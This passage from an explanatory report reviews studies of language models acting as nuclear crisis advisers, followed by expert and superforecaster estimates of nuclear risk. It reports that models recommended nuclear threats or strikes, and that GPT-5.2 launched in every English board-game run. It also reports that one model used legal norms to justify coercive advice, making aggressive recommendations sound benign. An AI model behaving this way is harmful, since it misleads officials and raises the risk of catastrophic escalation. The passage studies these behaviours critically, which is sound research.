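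*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the accident rule. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they happened 46 times, in 86 per cent of the games. The totals for each model include them. Payne writes that GPT had "proved willing" to start a full strategic war, although GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser actions both times. One was a final warning, one step below full war, so any accident from there would produce full war. Claude often threatened cities, two steps below full war, and may have avoided the same result partly by luck.

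The accident rule also affects the figures for tactical nuclear use, because an accident could turn a threat into a recorded nuclear strike. The category also includes every action ranked above a limited strike, and two of those are threats or preparations to attack cities, in which no weapon goes off. The 95 per cent figure may therefore be somewhat too high as a measure of deliberate nuclear use. These problems probably do not explain most of the figure, because the models often chose tactical strikes and gave reasons for them.

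### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 short scenarios written by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI. Of these, 76 were about escalation and the others were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

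In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Even a model that gave its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). But some of the changes were large, and an official who asked only once would not see them. For 24 per cent of the prompts, the five answers included both nuclear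 and non-nuclear options, and for 11 per cent they included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

The models' advice varied by country even when the rest of the scenario stayed the same. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, such as Pakistan's threat of early nuclear use. In a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

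The difference could still mislead someone who used a model to predict an opponent's behaviour. If the model exaggerated North Korea's readiness to make nuclear threats, for example, an American official might expect an attack when North Korea was not planning one. The benchmark did not test predictions, and it has no answers from human experts to show whether 31 per cent is too high.

Added sentences had a smaller effect. Some versions included sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, a Chinese model. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek chose nuclear options significantly more often.

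Models that were cautious in a crisis were not always cautious on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate with arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. This may be partly because the arms control questions offered only two choices, to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

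### Newer models and other languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, including several released after those in Payne's tournament. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether the country was losing, level or already certain to win without a launch, and gave the prompt in four languages. The table shows how often four of the models launched in 30 attempts.

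| Model | Losing, English | Certain to win, English | Certain to win, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

In another experiment, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With victory already certain, the model launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese more often mentioned moral concerns and lost lives. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. This is plausible, but Touchent could not examine the training data.

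Switching languages would be an unreliable safeguard. In the same situation, Gemini Pro launched more often in French and Portuguese than in English, and did so every time. In the English tests, just telling Claude Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

Companies have released stronger models since these studies, so the percentages may be a poor guide to the models that officials could use now. The effects of wording and context deserve more attention, because they appear in several generations of models.

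### Why the studies disagree

The same model, GPT-5.2, took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so differences between models cannot explain its contrasting results.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Benchmark question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 8 of 8 appearances |
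| Touchent's board game, in English | Every attempt |

The results differ partly because the studies asked models to achieve different things. Touchent's board game guaranteed victory to a model that launched, and Payne's games usually gave territory to the side that escalated further. The benchmark asked for a recommendation and had no score. A model that treats the board game as just a game may launch because launching wins, as a person might. The result still has some relevance to real crises, because an official could also describe one to a model as a contest to win.

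Payne's games also gave the models many more chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns, or roughly 31 actions across both sides. If each action independently had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11 per cent of its actions. At a rate of 2 per cent, just above the highest in the benchmark, about 47 per cent of games would still include a strike. In practice one strike tends to provoke another, so the strikes would cluster in fewer games. But the gap between "95 per cent of games" and "under 2 per cent of answers" is still smaller than it seems.

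The available options also matter. The benchmark offered five choices for a single decision, including not escalating. Payne's models could choose from many nuclear steps and had to respond to an opponent that was also escalating. The benchmark is therefore better for measuring how a change in the question affects a model, while repeated games are better for studying how each model's moves lead the other to escalate. Real advice would probably differ from both, because officials can ask follow-up questions, and a model could suggest private talks or waiting for more information.

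### Making a model more cautious

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that critics have been too quick to call for restrictions on such models. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two simple ways of making it less aggressive.

Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38 per cent. Lowering it almost to zero reduced the score by 48 per cent. Changing the instructions also helped. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent, but asking the model to write private notes on balancing its goals against the risks lowered it by 28 per cent, and asking for notes on how to de-escalate lowered it by 57 per cent.

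A lower temperature helps when the dangerous option is unlikely. Suppose a model gives one option a 90 per cent chance and another a 10 per cent chance at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares both numbers before rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent, so the second option's chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. But if the nuclear option is the most likely one, the same change makes the model choose it even more consistently. A low temperature would also hide some of the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found, without making the model's most likely answer any better.

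With the de-escalation notes, the number of nuclear attacks fell to zero. The original average was 0.08 per country, which across eight countries and ten games is only about six attacks among roughly 2,560 actions. If most of these happened in one or two games, the next ten games could have had none by chance. The fall in the overall score is better evidence that the notes had an effect.

The experiment shows that users can make a model more cautious, but an official who wants a bold plan could write instructions that make it less cautious. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the cautious countries still achieved their goals, which matters because a model that always recommends backing down could also give bad advice.

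### Comparing models with people

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models took part in crisis exercises that American students had already completed. The exercises covered Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire, and did not involve decisions about nuclear use. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

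The fall in agreement suggests that a model which imitates people well at the start of a crisis may stop doing so as the crisis develops. The models were not necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the students, and another group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, even though both they and the students chose more severe actions in the second round.

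Reassuring language can therefore accompany escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a simulated dispute over Greenland, one model playing the United States justified coercive actions by citing legal norms. An official who read only that justification might miss how aggressive the advice was.

### From simulated wars to real ones

Some analysts already use language models to argue for particular nuclear policies. Keay and Peters (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a war over Taiwan 100 times under each of several conditions, and gave it material from an earlier tabletop exercise with 15 people. In the basic version, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5 per cent of runs and China did so in about 15 per cent. When the United States had more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons in the region, China's rate of first use fell to about 10 per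 cent and China won less often. In their Heritage Foundation paper, *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters recommend that the United States acquire more such weapons and consider predelegation for certain targets.

With samples of 100 runs, the fall from 15 to 10 per cent could be due to chance. More runs could establish what GPT-5.1 tends to produce, but not whether China would behave that way, because all the runs share one model's assumptions and the theory that Keay and Peters built into its instructions. A false assumption in the model, such as that extra American weapons would deter China, would affect any additional runs too.

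In response to Payne, Panda and Reddie (2026) make a broader version of this objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between models provide data only about the models. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the famous books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts would learn only the threats.

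Payne partly agrees. He says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that researchers must check simulations against known patterns of human reasoning before relying on them. Panda and Reddie think models are useful for preparing wargames, suggesting an opponent's possible moves and analysing what human players said. The three disagree more about whether a game between models can help explain a crisis between people.

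In these experiments, the same model can recommend restraint or a nuclear strike depending on a deadline, a stated goal or the language in which it reasons. An official who might take advice from a model should therefore ask the same question several times, vary the wording and find out what instructions the model has received. Testing a model only in calm, open-ended scenarios is not enough, because GPT-5.2 looked safest in those conditions.

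The experiments measure only what the model recommends, so none of the percentages is an estimate of the chance of war. Because the experiments start with a crisis already under way, they also cannot show how often such crises happen. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of its answers would raise the risk only if someone consulted it in a real crisis, its advice reached a leader, and the leader did something more dangerous than they would have done without it. The advice might even reduce the risk if the leader would otherwise have been more aggressive. The wargames with AI advisers that Rautenbach recommends could begin to show which effect is more common.

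## Forecasts and expert estimates of nuclear risk

Some researchers ask people how likely a nuclear war is instead of simulating a crisis. The answers vary widely, partly because people disagree and partly because the questions are about different events.

### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They asked both groups how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

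The median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent among the experts, 1 per cent among the superforecasters and 10 per cent among a separate sample of 401 members of the public. The middle half of estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent for the experts, from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and from 1 to 35 per cent for the public.

Experts and superforecasters who gave high estimates often mentioned new military technology, the weakening of arms control and wars involving nuclear powers. Those who gave low estimates stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

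Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, including a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which 169 people forecast various catastrophes. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a separate forecasting project, estimated the risk of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 and rated an accident or a false alarm as the most likely cause of nuclear escalation. The table converts each estimate into a constant yearly risk.

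| Who made the forecast | Event | Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
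| Forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war begins in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The table does not show that experts have become less worried since 2005, because its estimates cover events of very different sizes. A single nuclear attack might kill thousands of people, while a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million. None of these surveys put the same question to experts in different years, so they cannot show whether experts think the risk has risen as AI and cyber tools have spread.

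The share of Americans who told pollsters that a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely rose from 34 per cent in February 2022 to 67 per cent in February 2024. Different organisations asked the same question in the two polls, and the first poll took place just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither poll asked people for their reasons, so the rise is not evidence about technology.

### What 81 years without nuclear use can show

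A small yearly risk adds up to a large one if it lasts long enough. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares this to flight delays. Someone who takes 100 flights, each with a 1-in-100 chance of a significant delay, will probably have at least one, because the chance of avoiding any delay is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In the same way, a yearly nuclear risk of 1 per cent adds up to a 63 per cent chance over a century, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

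No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the yearly chance of nuclear use had been constant at *p*, the chance of going 81 years without it would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.6 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the record rules out only higher values. That figure is an upper limit, and the actual risk could be far lower.

The record of years without nuclear use is too short to reveal a doubling of the yearly risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The chance of 81 years without nuclear use is about 67 per cent at the lower rate and 44 per cent at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be only about 60 per cent confident in the lower one. This assumes that the rate was constant throughout, and if the risk doubled only in the past ten years, the evidence is weaker still. Ruling out a constant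 risk of 1 per cent would take about 300 years without nuclear use.

The record also cannot show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The chance of going 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe that killed 10 million people would have been about 82 per cent at the experts' yearly rate and 96 per cent at the superforecasters' rate. Counting near misses does not settle the question either, because the lists that Williams and colleagues compare range from one near miss every two years to one every 24 years, depending on what they include.

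### Splitting the risk into steps

Forecasters can divide the total risk into parts that are easier to think about. In a simple version, the yearly chance of nuclear use is the chance that a serious crisis begins, multiplied by the chance it becomes a war, multiplied by the chance the war leads to nuclear use. The table uses invented numbers and shows where AI and cyber tools could act.

| Step | Invented chance | How the tools might raise it | How they might lower it |
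|---|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis begins this year | 20% | A government blames its rival for someone else's hacking | Better intelligence corrects a false belief about a rival |
| The crisis turns into a war | 10% | A leader with a secret cyber exploit refuses to back down | Faster analysis gives leaders more time to negotiate |
| The war leads to nuclear use | 10% | An attack on a shared network looks like the start of a nuclear strike | AI exposes a false warning |

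Multiplying the three chances gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent a year. If AI and cyber tools raised each chance by about a quarter, the result would roughly double (1.26³ is about 2). Too few crises occur for anyone to detect changes of that size. A launch caused by a false alarm in peacetime would skip the first two steps, so a full estimate would have to add that risk separately.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports an experiment that used a longer chain. In 2024, 36 people, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, took part in workshops on North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 that began with 25 deaths. For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of moving from one stage to the next:

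1. another 100 people die;
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert;
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region;
4. the United States uses one;
5. the adversary strikes an American state with a nuclear weapon.

Participants could also give a probability for skipping stages. They discussed how each stage might come about but did not share their probabilities, to avoid influencing one another.

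For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. The highest implied a chance of roughly one in 11, and the lowest implied roughly one in 10²¹.

Multiplication explains part of this gap. Someone who puts each of the five steps at 10 per cent gets a total of one in 100,000, while someone who puts each at 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the very smallest numbers all mean roughly that the participant considered the event practically impossible. But even without the extreme answers, the estimates were too scattered to show whether a crisis with China, Russia or North Korea was the most dangerous.

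Participants said that it was hard to predict how a crisis would escalate, but each participant assigned, on average, 70 to 75 per cent of the risk to one of the 16 possible routes to a strike on an American state. They disagreed about which route was most likely, and as a group chose five to eight different ones for each crisis. Participants did not have to estimate the chance of skipping stages, which may have led them to favour routes that passed through every stage.

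### Early alerts and escalation after first use

The workshops' estimates were closer to each other on nuclear alerts. They implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it would do so before 100 people had died. One reason participants gave for an alert was the adversary's fear that its nuclear forces might not survive. AI and cyber tools could therefore have an effect at this stage, long before anyone considers launching.

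The Carnegie Endowment also calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in the chance of each step would reduce the risk of a strike on an American state. On average, cuts to the later steps reduced the risk most, because most of the likely routes passed through them. But when participants heard which step mattered most in their own estimates, they often struggled to think of a practical way to make it less likely. The Carnegie Endowment therefore sees efforts to discourage early alerts as a promising and somewhat neglected way to reduce the risk.

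Participants were fairly optimistic about what would happen after the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would be most likely to end with the adversary's first use in the region and least likely to end with a strike on an American state. This optimism may partly reflect a broad definition of nuclear use, which included any explosion outside the adversary's territory. Participants thought the first use would most likely be a test or demonstration, and that the United States would probably not respond to one with a nuclear weapon, but a war could be much harder to stop after a city had been destroyed.

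### Estimates that mention AI or cyber tools

The Carnegie workshops compared crises rather than technologies, so their results cannot show how much AI or cyber tools add to the risk. Williams and colleagues came closer to showing this by asking participants how several policies and events would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045.

| Policy or event | Change in experts' forecast (median) | Change in superforecasters' forecast (median) |
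|---|---|---|
| Five major nuclear powers agree on AI risks and suspend high-risk AI in NC3 | 20% lower | 7% lower |
| At least two nuclear-armed states ban cyberattacks on each other's NC3 | 10% lower | None |
| All declared nuclear-armed states promise human control of launches | None | None |
| Missile submarines become significantly less reliable for retaliation | 10% higher | None |
| Nuclear and conventional systems become more entangled | 10% higher | None |
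| Nuclear systems become more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats | None | 10% higher |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States kills more than 500 people in a year | About three times as high | Almost three times as high |

These are proportional changes, so a 20 per cent cut would lower a forecast of 5 per cent to 4 per cent. In the first row, Williams and colleagues asked participants to consider only the effect of the change. In the other rows, participants also took into account what an event would reveal about the world. For example, a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would probably mean that relations had already improved, so the ban itself might reduce the risk by less than 10 per cent.

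Taken literally, the experts' answer in the first row implies that the AI risks covered by the policy make up at least a fifth of the danger up to 2045, but there are several reasons for caution. Some participants cited better cooperation between the powers as a benefit, although Williams and colleagues had asked them to ignore what the policy would reveal about relations. Participants also read in the policy description that current AI was error-prone and largely inscrutable, which may have encouraged them to expect a benefit. Among the experts, 22 per cent expected no effect. Some participants doubted that any state would give AI a role in nuclear decisions.

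The answer also leaves out AI used outside NC3 and any AI that lowers the risk. In mid-2024, the participants were judging a future policy, not how much AI had already changed the danger.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a related project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which professional forecasters estimated how likely possible confidence-building measures were to succeed. That is a different question from how much AI changes the risk of war. None of these studies isolates the total effect of AI or cyber tools on that risk.

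The last row of the table suggests that experts and superforecasters worry far more about wars between nuclear powers than about any of the listed changes in technology. But a war is a single dramatic event that technology could help cause, so the answers about wars and the answers about technology are not separate shares of the same total.

### Objections to the numbers

Forecasters normally improve by finding out whether they were right, but nobody has had that kind of feedback about nuclear war. Most of the evidence for forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the experts' median forecast. The third of experts who did worst at this had a median forecast of 25 per cent for a catastrophe, compared with 2 per cent for the third who did best. The highest forecasts may have come from people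 with poorer judgement, but predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting a war, and someone who knows that their view is unusual could also be right.

Another problem is deciding which events count. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would not have counted as a conflict in the survey, which required more than 500 deaths in a year. The Pahalgam attack that led to it killed 26 people, fewer than the 30 required by the survey's question about terrorism in India. A precise threshold can exclude a dangerous crisis, but it avoids the arguments a vague one causes about whether a forecast was right.

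Forecasters may also agree because they share assumptions. Specialists read many of the same books and study the same few crises, so 110 answers contain much less information than 110 independent measurements would. Most participants in the survey lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from Eastern Europe or East Asia. If Western experts misunderstand how Chinese officers would treat a false alarm, for example, surveying more Western experts will not correct the mistake.

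Defenders of forecasting reply that governments act on estimates anyway, and that unstated ones are no better. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, American military chiefs put the chance of success at about 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that it was "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence saw a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Biden administration apparently responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using them.

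There is good reason to state estimates clearly, but clarity does not make them accurate. The Carnegie Endowment wants intelligence agencies to show leaders the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure. A president who hears "5 per cent" might act differently if told that the advisers' estimates ranged from 0.1 to 40 per cent. Even advisers who agree on a number may have different routes to war in mind, which call for different precautions.

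The forecasts can be partly checked in 2030, when a panel is due to judge whether nuclear weapons and their control systems have become significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats since 2024. The median expert put the chance of a yes at 60 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 50 per cent.
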